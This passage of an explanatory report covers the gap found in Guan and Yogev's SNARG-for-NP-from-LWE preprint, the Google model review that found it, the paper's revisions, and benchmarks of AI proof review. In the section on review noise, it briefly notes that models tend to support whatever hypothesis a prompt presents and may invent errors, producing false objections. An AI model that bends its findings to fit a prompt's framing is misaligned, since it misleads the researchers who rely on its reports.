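However, the reduction can't make this list because it doesn't have $\Pi$. It has only the commitment and the few symbols the cheater opened. The argument guarantees that a suitable $\Pi$ exists, but finding it could require searching exponentially many strings.

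Guan and Yogev avoid this problem by having the reduction build a substitute string $\Pi'$, with the opened symbols $a$ in the positions $Q$ and an arbitrary filler symbol everywhere else. The reduction can compute everything about $\Pi'$, including the list of values of $\gamma$ for which the decider would be wrong. The verifier accepts $\Pi'$ on the coins $\rho$ because it sees the same symbols as before. By consistency, the decider must then treat the two strings alike. It rejected on the shadow of $\Pi$, so it also rejects on the shadow $z'$ of $\Pi'$. The hidden $\gamma$ must therefore be on the list that the reduction can compute.

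That leaves these possibilities when a false statement gets through:

| Decider on the committed shadow $z$ | Decider on the stand-in's shadow $z'$ | What excludes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Either | Sparsity and the hash function |
| Rejects | Rejects | Correctness and the encryption of $\gamma$ |
| Rejects | Accepts | Consistency |

Without perfect consistency, nothing rules out the last row. The coins are outside the small set that the hash function avoids, because the decider rejects on $z$. The hidden $\gamma$ is missing from the reduction's list, because the decider answers correctly on the stand-in. The decider answers incorrectly on $\Pi$, but the reduction cannot exploit this because it does not have $\Pi$. Such a forgery would not break the hash function or the encryption in any way the proof could detect. Jain and Jin, the outside cryptographers who checked the finding,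 concluded that the reduction fails without perfect consistency.

The same assumption is visible in the final bound on the cheater's chance of success. Leaving out the security parameters, Guan and Yogev's revision gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{SNARG}} \le z_{\text{VC}} + \kappa_{\text{VC}} + \varepsilon_{\text{CI}} + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_c \cdot 2^{r_F} \cdot z_{\text{VC}}$$

Here $z_{\text{VC}}$ is the cheater's chance of telling which function the parameters hide, $\kappa_{\text{VC}}$ is the chance that the commitment fails to bind, $\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}$ is the chance of defeating the hash function, and $r_F$ is the number of bits in $\gamma$. The terms with $\varepsilon_c$ account for the decider's mistakes. The bound has no term for failures of consistency, because the definition requires perfect consistency.

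Adding $\delta$ to the right-hand side would not be a valid repair, because $\delta$ bounds the failure rate for a pair of strings chosen before $\gamma$, and here the cheater's string comes after it. The usual way to show that, for almost every $\gamma$, no string causes trouble is to add up the risks over all $2^{\ell}$ strings of $\ell$ bits, which requires $\delta$ to be below $2^{-\ell}$. With $r_F$ random bits, any nonzero failure probability is at least $2^{-r_F}$, so $\gamma$ would have to be longer than the string itself.

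To make its list, the reduction tries all $2^{r_F}$ values of $\gamma$, so the encryption has to withstand an attacker with that much time. Encryption that strong would need keys longer than the PCP string. The commitment, which is an encrypted shadow, would also be longer than the string, so the SNARG would no longer be succinct. Searching for $\Pi$ by brute force has the same problem, since it takes about $2^{\ell}$ steps.

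These calculations rule out two simple patches to this style of proof, though other repairs might exist.

### A gap, an attack and a false theorem

The scheme may still be secure even though the proof failed, and someone may later find a valid proof. Showing that it is insecure would require an efficient program that reads the public parameters and gets a false statement accepted with more than negligible probability.

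Woodruff and colleagues come close to saying that such a program exists. They write that statistical consistency "opened the door" to an adversary who finds bad randomness values, breaks the link between a proof and its shadow, and forges an argument for a false statement. But they give no algorithm, running time or success probability for this attack, and they say only that bad values "could exist", without showing one. As of early December 2026, nobody has published a concrete attack on the December scheme. zkSecurity describes a bug in a paper, and the current abstract by Guan and Yogev does not mention an attack on the first version.

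The proof's use of $\gamma$ is another reason for caution. In the formal construction in Guan and Yogev's revision, the real parameters hide the dummy function, and $\gamma$ appears only after the substitution made in the proof, so a cheater facing the real system would have no hidden $\gamma$ to exploit. (Their informal overview more loosely describes $\gamma$ as encrypted in the parameters.) If the December scheme had the same kind of setup, bad values of $\gamma$ would prevent the proof from ruling out forgery, but would not by themselves give anyone a way to forge. The sentence about forgery in Woodruff and colleagues is best read in that sense.

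Researchers have published attacks on related systems. Guan and Yogev cite several papers on the risks of replacing a random oracle with a real hash function, including a 2025 paper by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov on practical attacks against Fiat–Shamir. The 2019 result by Bartusek and colleagues depends on a commitment built for the purpose. None of these is an attack on the December scheme.

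According to the revision, no attack can work against every version of Micali's construction, because Guan and Yogev now have a security proof for one version. That proof doesn't apply to the December scheme, because the proved version uses a commitment built with iO, while the original commitment was based on lattices. The original scheme's security is unknown, since it no longer has a valid proof but nobody has broken it.

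The theorem says that if LWE is sub-exponentially hard, then a SNARG for all of NP exists. Even an attack that completely broke Guan and Yogev's scheme would leave that statement open, because a different scheme might work. Woodruff and colleagues report that the main theorem "does not hold", but they are discussing the failed reduction, so the phrase can only mean that the theorem no longer has a proof.

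The theorem says that if LWE is hard, then a SNARG for NP exists. Refuting it would be very hard, because someone would have to prove both that LWE is hard and that no SNARG for NP exists. Proving that LWE is hard would also prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done, because a proposed solution to a set of noisy equations is easy to check. If LWE turned out to be easy, the theorem would be true simply because its premise was false.

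Cryptographers still treat the question as open. In June 2026, Hsieh and colleagues wrote that the most pressing question about SNARGs is whether standard assumptions such as LWE are enough to build them.

The result of Hsieh and colleagues gives some reason to think that SNARGs for NP exist. It relies on four assumptions: LWE, the new assumption about unprovable statements, another standard assumption about groups used in cryptography, and the common belief that randomness does not make certain computations much faster. If the other three hold and SNARGs for NP do not exist, the new assumption must be false. Hsieh and colleagues show that its failure would give a surprisingly simple answer to a challenge in proof complexity that Alexander Razborov posed in 2015, which they consider too good to be true. The approach of Devadas and colleagues also suggests that SNARGs for NP exist, but only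 if their conjecture about polynomials is right.

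## How the review was run and the finding confirmed

Nearly everything public about the review comes from a few pages by Guan, Woodruff and Yogev, which describe one preprint and one finding. A single case can show that this kind of review can produce such a finding, but not how often it would do so again or which part of the method was responsible.

The preprint was only days old when the model read it, and nobody had publicly reported the gap, so the model could hardly have learned the answer from its training data. This is an advantage over most tests of AI reviewers. Tests on older papers carry a greater risk that the answer was in the training data. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), for example, used papers whose errors had already led to corrections or retractions.

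Its main weakness is selection. Woodruff and colleagues set out to collect successful collaborations between researchers and Gemini, so they would have left out a review that found nothing. For example, a hypothetical reviewer that catches only one fatal error in twenty would still have a 92% chance of catching at least one if it reviewed 50 fatally flawed papers. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev say that the review was part of an experiment on what AI models can do in theoretical computer science, but not how many papers the experiment covered or why they chose this one. A preprint that claims to settle a decades-old question with two new components is probably also more likely than average to contain a serious error.

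### The five steps

Guan, Woodruff and Yogev call their instructions an "iterative self-correction prompt" and say that they wanted the model to act as a meticulous and adversarial reviewer. As published, the prompt has five steps:

1. Write a first review that is strictly objective and deals only with errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticise that review. Verify every derivation, look for hallucinations (things the model has made up), and make sure that every claimed error is substantive.
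3. Write a revised review that includes the corrections.
4. Criticise the review again, to refine its logic and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Produce a final review that meets strict mathematical standards.

The two rounds of criticism have somewhat different purposes. Step 2 is mostly meant to remove accusations that fail the check. Step 4 also sends the model back to parts of the paper it may have skipped. Coverage matters in a paper like this one because readers can see the gap only by comparing distant passages. The definition and the construction were close together in the preprint, but the mismatch between them matters only because of the security proof, which comes two sections later in Guan and Yogev's revision.

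The prompt also set rules for how the model had to report its conclusions. It could use the label "Complete Proof" only if it had verified every step. If it found any gap, it had to use "Structured Partial Progress" instead and mark each gap or unproven assumption with a specific tag.

The same two labels appear in another of the case studies, where a different group used them in prompting Gemini to write a new proof. There the labels describe the model's own work, and the group told the model that a rigorous partial result was far better than a flawed complete one. The cryptography prompt ends with a line that begins "For your proof", which also fits a request to write a proof better than a request to review one. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev do not explain how the labels worked for a proof that someone else had written.

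zkSecurity classes the method as "LLM-as-a-Judge", a general name for using a language model to assess output, including its own. The company uses similar loops when it audits code, and it has found them more effective when a different agent or a different model does the criticising. It adds that it does not know why this happens, or whether the effect is real. Google's published prompt asks one model to write the review and also to criticise it.

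### Why Google did not just ask for a check

Guan, Woodruff and Yogev say they avoided simply asking the model to "check the proof" because, in their experience, standard prompts often lead to superficial reviews or hallucinations when the mathematics is complex. A better prompt therefore has to make the model scrutinize both the paper, so that it catches real errors, and its own objections, so that it doesn't report false ones.

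They give no figures for this, but later work at Google partly supports them. Jayaram and colleagues found that a Gemini model caught a little over half of a set of known proof errors in a single call, while a multi-stage tool built on the same model caught about nine in ten. They observed that the model was more likely to accept complex claims without scrutiny in a single call. However, their tool divides each paper into segments and assigns several agents to them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a longer prompt.

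Shorter requests also worked in some of the other case studies. One group asked Gemini to look for flaws in a theorem that the group believed was correct. Gemini found an error in the proof, which compared two sets of parameters defined over different sets of inputs. The disproof of the 2015 conjecture on allocating items came from a one-sentence request to find an open question in a paper and solve it, with a standard text about rigour attached.

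Measuring what the five steps contributed would require running the same model on the same preprint with a plain prompt, and Guan, Woodruff and Yogev report no such run. The model may have found the gap in its first review and kept it through both rounds of criticism, in which case one reading would have been enough. Or it may have found the gap only when writing the second or third version of the review. The intermediate drafts would show which happened, but Google has not published them.

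Woodruff and colleagues conclude that the case proves models can already find subtle flaws in advanced proofs "when guided by rigorous, adversarial self-correction protocols". The case does prove that a model can find such a flaw, but it doesn't show that the guidance was necessary or that it would usually be enough.

### What Google has not published

| Item | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
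| Model | "A Google-internal LLM" | The exact model and version |
| Instructions | The five steps and the two labels | The "rigor text" and the tag for gaps |
| Review | A summary of one finding | The full review and the earlier drafts |
| Runs on the preprint | Nothing | How many there were, and how many found the gap |
| Other papers | A remark that authors submitting to STOC received similar feedback | How many papers this prompt was tried on, and the results |
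| False alarms | A remark that the output contained noise | How many claimed errors were wrong |

The other case studies also omit the "rigor text". In the account of the 2015 conjecture, the researchers say that they added a prompt asking for rigour and thorough checking throughout the paper, and that they do not specify its details. The published cryptography prompt has a bracketed placeholder where this text would go.

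Outsiders can check the error in the December version of Guan and Yogev's paper, but they can't repeat the review, because nobody outside Google can give the same model the same instructions and see whether it finds the gap again. A different model with different instructions about rigour might do better or worse, but either result would be weak evidence about the original run.

The number of runs matters because people have to read the output. Jayaram and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that raises ten possible issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Ten independent readings would produce about 100 issues to sort through for one expected hit, and there would be about a 35% chance that none of the readings had caught the error. It would be much more impressive if Google's model found the SNARG gap on its only attempt than if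 a researcher picked out the one review in thirty that caught it. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev refer to "the model's final review" in the singular, which suggests one run but doesn't rule out others.

### The noise in the review

Jain and Jin told Google that the review contained some noise as well as the correct finding. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev describe the noise as "flagging other, less relevant issues" and give no examples. zkSecurity noted that this leaves open the important question of whether the review included false positives, meaning claimed errors that were not errors.

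"Less relevant" could describe a correct but unimportant objection, such as one about a typo or a missing definition. It could also describe a false objection that an expert would reject after reading the passage. A reader can deal with a typo in seconds, but rejecting a false claim that a lemma fails may mean working through the whole lemma, which can take hours in a long cryptography paper.

Google's experience with related tools suggests that some of the noise in the SNARG review may have been incorrect. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) mention occasional hallucinations in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, and say that authors in the STOC trial "filtered out the noise" and kept the important and correct parts. Jayaram and colleagues list false claims that a proof is incorrect among the problems users reported most often.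 Neither source describes the SNARG review, so that review may still have contained no false accusations.

A single false alarm would do little harm here, because two specialists were willing to read the output. The false alarm rate matters more when an AI reviewer reads many papers. Suppose five of 100 preprints contain a fatal error and the reviewer catches all five. If it also wrongly reports a fatal error in one in five of the 95 sound papers, it raises 19 false alarms, and only 5 of the 24 papers it flags are broken. These numbers are invented, and the real ones for Google's prompt are not known. zkSecurity also asked whether the technique works reliably on a large sample of papers.

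The adversarial wording is another reason to want that rate. Woodruff and colleagues warn that models tend to support whatever hypothesis a prompt presents, which they noticed when they asked for proofs of false conjectures. They recommend neutral requests such as "prove or refute". Asking a model to act as an adversarial reviewer suggests that there are errors to find, so the same tendency might lead it to invent some. The self-criticism in step 2 is an obvious safeguard, but the noise in the final review shows that it left some irrelevant material. How well it removed false claims can't be judged without the full text.

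### From the critique to the authors' agreement

Google's researchers had Jain and Jin check the finding before telling Guan and Yogev, who therefore did not have to answer an accusation that might have been a hallucination. Jain and Jin read the preprint and the model's detailed critique and judged the gap fatal, and Guan and Yogev then agreed.

Jin was well qualified to judge the argument. Guan and Yogev's revision cites five papers that Jin co-wrote, including one that constructs SNARGs for P from LWE. Guan and Yogev say two of the five helped inspire their approach.

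Guan, Woodruff and Yogev call the experts' review "independent". Jain and Jin made their own judgement, but they had the critique when they made it, so they knew which definition to compare with which construction and why the difference mattered to the proof. Checking a specific objection like that is much easier than reading the whole paper without knowing where the problem is, or whether there is one. Their review therefore tested whether the finding was correct, but not whether they or anyone else would have found the gap unaided.

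To test that, Google could have given other cryptographers the preprint without the critique and the same few days to review it. Guan, Woodruff and Yogev report no such comparison. After Guan announced the bug, a comparison using specialists would have been difficult because many would have heard that the paper was broken.

The experts did more than confirm the error, since their remark about noise means that they saw at least some of the other objections and judged them less important. How much sorting they had to do depends on how the review was written. According to Guan, Woodruff and Yogev, the model argued that the gap was more than a technicality. If the review put this objection first and called it fatal, the experts only had to confirm its ranking, but if it called several objections fatal, they had to work out which one was.

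Guan and Yogev, who knew the construction best and had the most to lose, also accepted the critique and withdrew their claim. If the weaker property had been enough for the proof, they would have had every reason to say so and keep their theorem. There is therefore little reason to worry that an expert accepted the critique too quickly because it was confidently worded.

Guan and Yogev then co-wrote the account of their own mistake, in which they state that the flaw was fatal and that a model had found it. Together with the judgement of Jain and Jin, this is strong evidence that the error is real.

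Their names are weaker evidence for what happened inside Google. Guan and Yogev could judge the mathematics, and they knew when and how the critique reached them, but they learned of the finding only after the model had run and the experts had checked it. Readers depend on Woodruff and his colleagues at Google for the number of attempts, the exact instructions and any help that people gave the model. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff state in their acknowledgements that Woodruff co-led the project behind Google's Paper Assistant Tool, so he has a professional interest in showing that AI review works. Nothing suggests that the account is inaccurate, but a full transcript would let readers check what Guan and Yogev could not.

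### The thanks to Manzur and Jin

In the acknowledgements of their early-2026 revision, Guan and Yogev thank Ignacio Manzur and Zhengzhong Jin for "meticulous feedback on an earlier draft of this paper". They do not say what the feedback was or which draft it concerned, and they do not mention Google, Gemini, Woodruff or Aayush Jain.

The thanks to Jin may refer to Jin's check for Google. But Jain did the same check and is not thanked, and Guan, Woodruff and Yogev do not name Manzur among the experts. The acknowledgement may therefore refer to something else, perhaps comments that Manzur and Jin sent directly to the authors. The "earlier draft" could be the December preprint, a version circulated privately before it, or one that Guan and Yogev wrote while repairing the paper in January.

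This matters to the claim that human readers missed the gap. If Manzur or Jin noticed it without the model's help, then people and the model found it at about the same time, and the case is weaker evidence of what AI review adds. If their comments concerned other parts of the paper, the acknowledgement has no bearing on the discovery. Other thanks in the same paragraph are more specific, crediting David Wu with pointing out missing citations and Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan with discussions of fully homomorphic encryption. zkSecurity's account doesn't mention Manzur, and its description of Guan's January announcement includes only that there was a bug, not who found it.

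These public accounts don't settle whether a person found the gap before the model did. The best evidence that no one did is the case report, which credits the model. Guan and Yogev signed it, and they would have known if Manzur or Jin had already told them about the gap.

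## What became of the paper and its claim

By its eighth revision, which the Cryptology ePrint Archive received on 27 September 2026, the preprint had a new title, a new main theorem and a longer list of assumptions. Guan and Yogev had kept their two inventions, PCP shadows and function vector commitments, but dropped the claim that cryptographers had celebrated in December, that LWE alone gives a SNARG for all of NP.

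### From a red note to a new title

The first change to the paper was a warning in red text that the proof of the main theorem had a gap, according to the case report. The warning probably appeared in January, after Guan announced the bug and before she announced a revised paper.

Guan and Yogev then narrowed their claim to one they could prove. *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model* dates from after 3 January 2026, when the archive received a paper it cites, and is probably the version Guan announced on 20 January. "Plain model" means that the proof uses no random oracle. The first of the paper's two main theorems says that if 3SAT has a PCP with a shadow, and some vector commitment can bind to the function that computes the shadow, then sub-exponential LWE gives a non-adaptive SNARG for 3SAT, and therefore for NP. The second theorem provides both the PCP and the commitment,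 but the commitment needs iO as well as LWE.

In the September version, Guan and Yogev put the conditional theorem first. In the abstract, they assume LWE and a suitable function vector commitment, and do not name iO. They include one way to build the commitment "from strong assumptions", but only to show that such a commitment can exist.

| Version | Main theorem | Assumptions | What the authors gave up |
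|---|---|---|---|
| *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, December 2025 | A SNARG for all of NP | Sub-exponential LWE | |
| The same paper with a red note, probably January 2026 | None with a valid proof | | The main theorem |
| *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, early 2026 | Micali's design gives a SNARG for all of NP | Sub-exponential LWE and iO | LWE as the only assumption |
| *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, September 2026 | The same, given a suitable commitment | LWE and the commitment | A main theorem with only familiar assumptions |

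### A shadow without randomness

In the early-2026 revision, Guan and Yogev removed the source of the gap, the shadow randomness, altogether.

Their new shadow is a table of the verifier's verdicts. The complete table is too long, so they shorten it by changing the verifier:

1. Take an ordinary PCP and list every outcome of the verifier's coins.
2. Divide the list into blocks, so that the number of blocks and the size of each block are both about the square root of the total.
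3. Have the new verifier pick one block at random, run the old check for every outcome in it, and accept only if all of them pass.
4. Let the shadow be a table with one bit per block, which is 1 if the whole block passes.

The decider then looks up the bit for the chosen block. A million outcomes make 1,000 blocks of 1,000, so the shadow is 1,000 bits long. The new verifier is as hard to fool as the old one, because if a statement is false, at most 500,000 of the million outcomes pass, and they can fill at most 500 blocks.

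Each bit of this shadow is exactly the new verifier's verdict, so the shadow is never wrong. It is therefore also consistent, because two strings with the same symbols in the places that a block's checks read must have the same bit for that block. Their other bits may differ, but the decider does not read those.

The security proof also becomes simpler. The bound on a cheater's success no longer includes the two terms for the decider's mistakes, and the reduction no longer has to build a substitute string, the step that required perfect consistency.

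However, the old verifier read only a constant number of symbols from the string, while the new one reads that many for each of the 1,000 checks in a block. Guan and Yogev also can't repeat the check fewer times, because their LWE-based hash function works only if the bad coins split into many independent pieces, and repeating the check splits them this way.

An instance of size one million needs about 400 repetitions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 400 random draws from 1,000 blocks select about 330 different blocks, so the prover would reveal the symbols behind about a third of all the checks. For an instance of size one trillion, the share falls to about 0.16%. The scheme is succinct in the mathematical sense, which describes how proof size grows with instance size, but it saves little at practical sizes.

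### The cost of the new commitment

Repairing the shadow did not restore the theorem, because the commitment now needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The commitment must bind the prover to the shadow of its string and let the prover open a few symbols with evidence that they come from the same string.

LWE is enough for the first task, because the commitment is simply the encrypted shadow that the prover computes with fully homomorphic encryption.

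The second task is harder. Let $Q$ be the opened positions, $a$ the symbols that the prover reveals there, and $cm$ the commitment. The prover has to show that

$$\text{there is a string } m \text{ with } m[Q] = a \text{ and } \mathrm{Eval}(m) = cm$$

where $\mathrm{Eval}$ is the encrypted computation of the shadow. This is an NP statement whose witness is the whole string, and the evidence for it has to be much shorter than the string. In other words, the prover needs a SNARG for NP. Guan and Yogev use an existing one, which other cryptographers had constructed from iO and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse).

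The revised scheme therefore contains a SNARG for NP as a component, and that component works better on its own. Applied directly to the original statement, the inner SNARG gives adaptive soundness and a message whose length does not grow with $n$, whereas the full scheme gives only non-adaptive soundness and a message of length about $\sqrt{n}$ times a factor that depends on the security level. The repaired theorem provides no new source of SNARGs beyond the line of work that Sahai and Waters began in 2014.

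The inner SNARG also weakens the binding, because it is sound only against cheaters with bounded computing power. A cheater with unlimited power could open symbols that do not match the committed shadow. Guan and Yogev still call the binding "statistical", a word cryptographers normally reserve for guarantees against unlimited cheaters, but their formal definition limits the cheater's size. The proof still works because it only has to exclude bounded cheaters.

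The December version probably avoided iO by using a shadow that a prover could compute up a tree in small steps, with a batch argument to show that every step was correct. The revision contains traces of an older design. In places it calls the shadow function a "tree algorithm", and it has background sections on Merkle trees and on LWE-based batch arguments, which prove many NP statements at once, although the new commitment uses neither. One theorem lists a query count of about $n^{10/11}$, while the new construction gives about $\sqrt{n}$. The new shadow, a table of verdicts, does not easily fit a step-by-step tree computation because each verdict depends on symbols scattered across the string. If so, the original shadow suited lattice tools but was sometimes inconsistent, and the revision replaced it with one that is always consistent but needs a much stronger commitment.

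### What the repaired theorem adds

Guan and Yogev present the result as evidence about Micali's design. The 2019 attack by Bartusek and colleagues worked for every hash function, but only with one peculiar commitment. That left open the possibility of a worse attack that works for every commitment, PCP and hash function.

One secure combination, however slow or artificial, is enough to rule out such an attack. The same reasoning already ruled out such an attack on Fiat–Shamir for many interactive proofs, with a correlation-intractable hash function as the counterexample. Guan and Yogev supply a counterexample for Micali's design, which starts from an argument. The inner SNARG shows only that the prover computed the commitment properly, which the prover could also do for a false statement. The result is not trivial, because the scheme still relies on the PCP and the coins from the hash function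 to reject false statements, as Micali's original does.

An attack that worked for every choice of components would also break this combination, and so would break either iO or LWE at the assumed strength. If secure iO turned out to be impossible, this counterexample would fail.

The early-2026 text goes further and states that any successful attack must rely on "specific, contrived choices" of components. The theorem does not support the word "contrived". It shows that one unusual combination is safe, but leaves open whether ordinary combinations, such as a Merkle tree with a standard hash function, are safe too. The September abstract makes the more careful claim that no attack succeeds for every choice of components.

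The later version also presents the missing piece as a research problem. If somebody built a suitable function vector commitment from LWE, the conditional theorem would give a SNARG for NP from LWE, which would justify the paper's original title. Building the commitment can't be easier than building such a SNARG, since the commitment would provide one. It may be about equally hard, because the commitment yields a non-adaptive SNARG, and an adaptive SNARG together with homomorphic encryption yields the commitment.

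Still, the new problem is more specific. In September, Guan and Yogev reported shadows in NC, the class of functions that shallow, highly parallel circuits can compute. In their abstract, they assume a commitment that can bind to anything a polynomial-size circuit computes. By the reasoning of the earlier conditional theorem, a commitment that handles only shallow circuits should be enough.

### Other routes to the original goal

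In June 2026, Hsieh and colleagues listed the assumptions from which cryptographers could build SNARGs for all of NP, and LWE by itself was not among them. The list included the three earlier routes and witness encryption, which lets someone encrypt a message so that only a person with a solution to a chosen puzzle can read it.

The closest approach had come five months earlier, when Devadas and colleagues posted their SNARG the day after Guan announced the bug. It relies on a conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers, plus either LWE or one of several other standard assumptions. They start from "non-signaling" PCPs, which resist a stronger kind of cheater, one that need not fix a string in advance. Its answers may depend on the whole set of questions, as long as the statistics of its answers to any smaller group of questions don't depend on what else the verifier asks. Their new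 observation was that exponentially long PCPs of this kind appear to avoid all the known barriers.

Their conjecture concerns Nullstellensatz proofs. Such a proof shows that one polynomial follows from others by writing it as a sum of multiples of them. For example, $x^2 - 1$ follows from $x - 1$, because

$$x^2 - 1 = (x + 1)(x - 1)$$

The multiplier here is $x + 1$, whose coefficients add up to 2. The conjecture is that, for one family of polynomials, there are multipliers whose coefficients have a total size below a certain limit.

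Unlike iO or LWE, this assumption does not concern computational hardness, so its truth does not depend on what future attackers can do. A proof would leave LWE as the only assumption and give a non-adaptive SNARG for all of NP from LWE, which is what Guan and Yogev had claimed in December. A disproof would remove the scheme's security proof, though the scheme might still be secure. Mathialagan, Devadas and colleagues present the conjecture as an open problem in *SNARGs for NP & Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, the slides for a talk on the work. The conjecture was also the subject of a talk on 9 March 2026, *On SNARGs for NP and Nullstellensatz Proofs*.

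Hsieh and colleagues found a new argument for the security of an existing scheme. Jin and colleagues had proved a 2024 construction sound for false statements whose falsity has a short proof in Extended Frege, a system of propositional logic that allows abbreviations for long formulas. If a cheater fools a variant of this scheme on a false statement, that statement's falsity has no short proof in Extended Frege, because otherwise the 2024 theorem would rule out the cheater. A successful cheater is therefore a certificate that a particular true formula is hard to prove in that system.

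Such certificates would be remarkable because the only known way to show that a given formula is hard for Extended Frege is to search through all the short proofs. Hsieh and colleagues assume that no general certification method can be proved correct in APC₁, a weak system of arithmetic. They then show that the scheme's security proof can be carried out in APC₁, so a successful cheater would contradict the assumption. Much of the paper rebuilds standard cryptography, including homomorphic encryption, within APC₁.

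The condition about provability is needed because a simpler assumption, that no such certificates exist at all, would contradict a standard conjecture in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. Hsieh and colleagues believe that their version is compatible with that conjecture. Their message length does not grow with the size of the statement, which is better than the $\sqrt{n}$ of the repaired Micali scheme. But they need three assumptions besides the new one, including LWE. A proof of the polynomial conjecture would bring the goal much closer than a better understanding of this assumption would.

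Work on restricted cases continued in November with *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), which contains an LWE-based SNARG for computations that consult an oracle (an outside source of answers). It assumes that LWE stays hard even for attackers who can query the oracle. Only someone with a secret key can check the proof. The proof also grows with the computation's memory, so the construction is not a general solution for NP. For example, a program that guesses values for a million variables and then checks a 3SAT formula clause by clause has to remember all million values, so its proof would be no shorter than the witness.

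As of early December 2026, there therefore still seems to be no SNARG for all of NP from LWE alone. Someone could also build one without improving any of these schemes. If LWE alone turned out to be enough for sufficiently strong iO, the 2014 construction of Sahai and Waters would turn that iO into a SNARG for NP.

### Effect on deployed systems

There is no report that the error affected any system in use. The auditors at zkSecurity discussed the bug in February and did not name any affected systems. The preprint described a theoretical construction, with no software to install.

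Existing systems also had no reason to depend on the theorem. As zkSecurity explains, hash-based proofs rely on the random oracle model, and Groth16, a widely used SNARK, relies on a knowledge assumption. Both justifications are as strong as they were before December. Even a correct version of the theorem would not have improved them, because it would have applied only to a scheme with Guan and Yogev's special commitment and hash function.

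Encryption based on LWE is also unaffected. The preprint was an attempt to derive SNARGs from LWE, and a mistake in that derivation is not evidence that LWE's noisy equations are easier to solve.

Anthropic announced a separate result in late November 2026 that did concern the security of lattices. It reported an algorithm that could in theory solve some problems about structured lattices, on which many of the new quantum-resistant systems rely. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) writes that the algorithm would need a quantum computer vastly more powerful than today's, and quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the result has no practical consequences for current security systems. He recommends having hash-based alternatives ready, and he has a commercial interest in them as co-inventor of the hash-based STARK proof system and head of StarkWare. Guan and Yogev used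 plain LWE, whose equations have random coefficients without the patterns of a structured lattice.

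## What larger tests show about AI review of proofs

The SNARG finding doesn't give a success rate because it has no denominator. Anyone deciding whether to trust a similar review of another paper needs two rates. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. A reviewer that objected to every line would have perfect recall but poor precision. Many published tests measure only recall, because measuring precision requires a complete list of a paper's errors, which very few research papers have.

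### The trial with STOC authors

Google's November 2025 trial with STOC 2026 authors is the natural place to look for a rate, because it used the same approach, according to the case report. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff told authors that taking part was optional and that the programme committee would not see the reviews. According to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, the tool ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and returned a summary, a list of possible mistakes and a list of typos. Their account does not mention the five-step prompt, so "the same approach" may mean only a similar idea.

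Google's accounts of the trial don't say how many STOC papers it included. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that over 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial had opted in. The number of STOC papers can be roughly estimated from two other totals. Jayaram and colleagues report over 4,700 papers across STOC and a later trial at the machine-learning conference ICML. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports about 4,500 for ICML alone. That leaves around 200 for STOC, give or take 100 for rounding. The STOC survey drew 124 replies, but co-authors could each reply, so these numbers do not give a response rate.

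Jayaram and colleagues report that 97% of those who replied would use the tool again and 92.7% found it very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. For 11.6%, or about 14 people, the tool had found a problem in their theory that they said took more than an hour to fix. One group had to change or add seven or eight pages because of a bug they had missed for months.

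Jayaram and colleagues call the 55.8% a strong positive result, but more than four in ten respondents would not say that most of the feedback was true. Nearly all respondents still wanted to use the tool again. These answers are compatible because authors know their own proofs and can dismiss a wrong objection quickly, while one correct objection may save the paper. An outsider would need much more time to dismiss each false objection. The survey can't measure recall, since authors don't know which errors the tool missed.

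Satisfaction figures can also depend on how they are counted. The ICML retrospective reports that 73.3% (about 637) of 869 replies rated the feedback very or mostly helpful. For the same trial, Jayaram and colleagues report 90.7% satisfaction (about 665) among 733 replies. A smaller group can't contain more satisfied people than the larger group it came from, so the two percentages must reflect different questions or different ways of counting.

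More than a third of the ICML respondents with theory in their papers reported a gap that took over an hour to fix, about three times the share of STOC respondents. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers are written to a lower standard of rigour. If so, the number of errors a tool finds depends heavily on how many the papers contain, which is another reason not to treat that number as a measure of the tool's ability.

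### Papers with known errors

Recall is easier to measure on papers whose errors are already known. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them with a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 unsupported objections for every correct one. The other models scored close to zero.

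Those figures are out of date. Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on the collection's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, 29 errors in 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in a single call, and Google's multi-stage tool found 26. The improvement since o3 is real but smaller than it looks, because Jayaram and colleagues left out errors in figures and accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original test required closer matches. With only 29 errors, chance alone means the multi-stage tool's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Jayaram and colleagues report no precision for this test.

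*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduces MathErrataBench, the newest and largest test. The benchmark contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most are real mistakes that the papers' own authors corrected in later versions. Each of 11 models read the full source of every paper and listed the issues it found.

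OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%. The serious issues are more comparable to the SNARG gap. Fully repairing one requires an essentially new proof or a major loss to the result, which fits the case of Guan and Yogev's theorem well. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, and the other ten models found between 53% and 89% of them. So by late 2026, a year after Google's unnamed model read the preprint, the best model could find nearly every error of that severity in a field where it had the full text of the paper.

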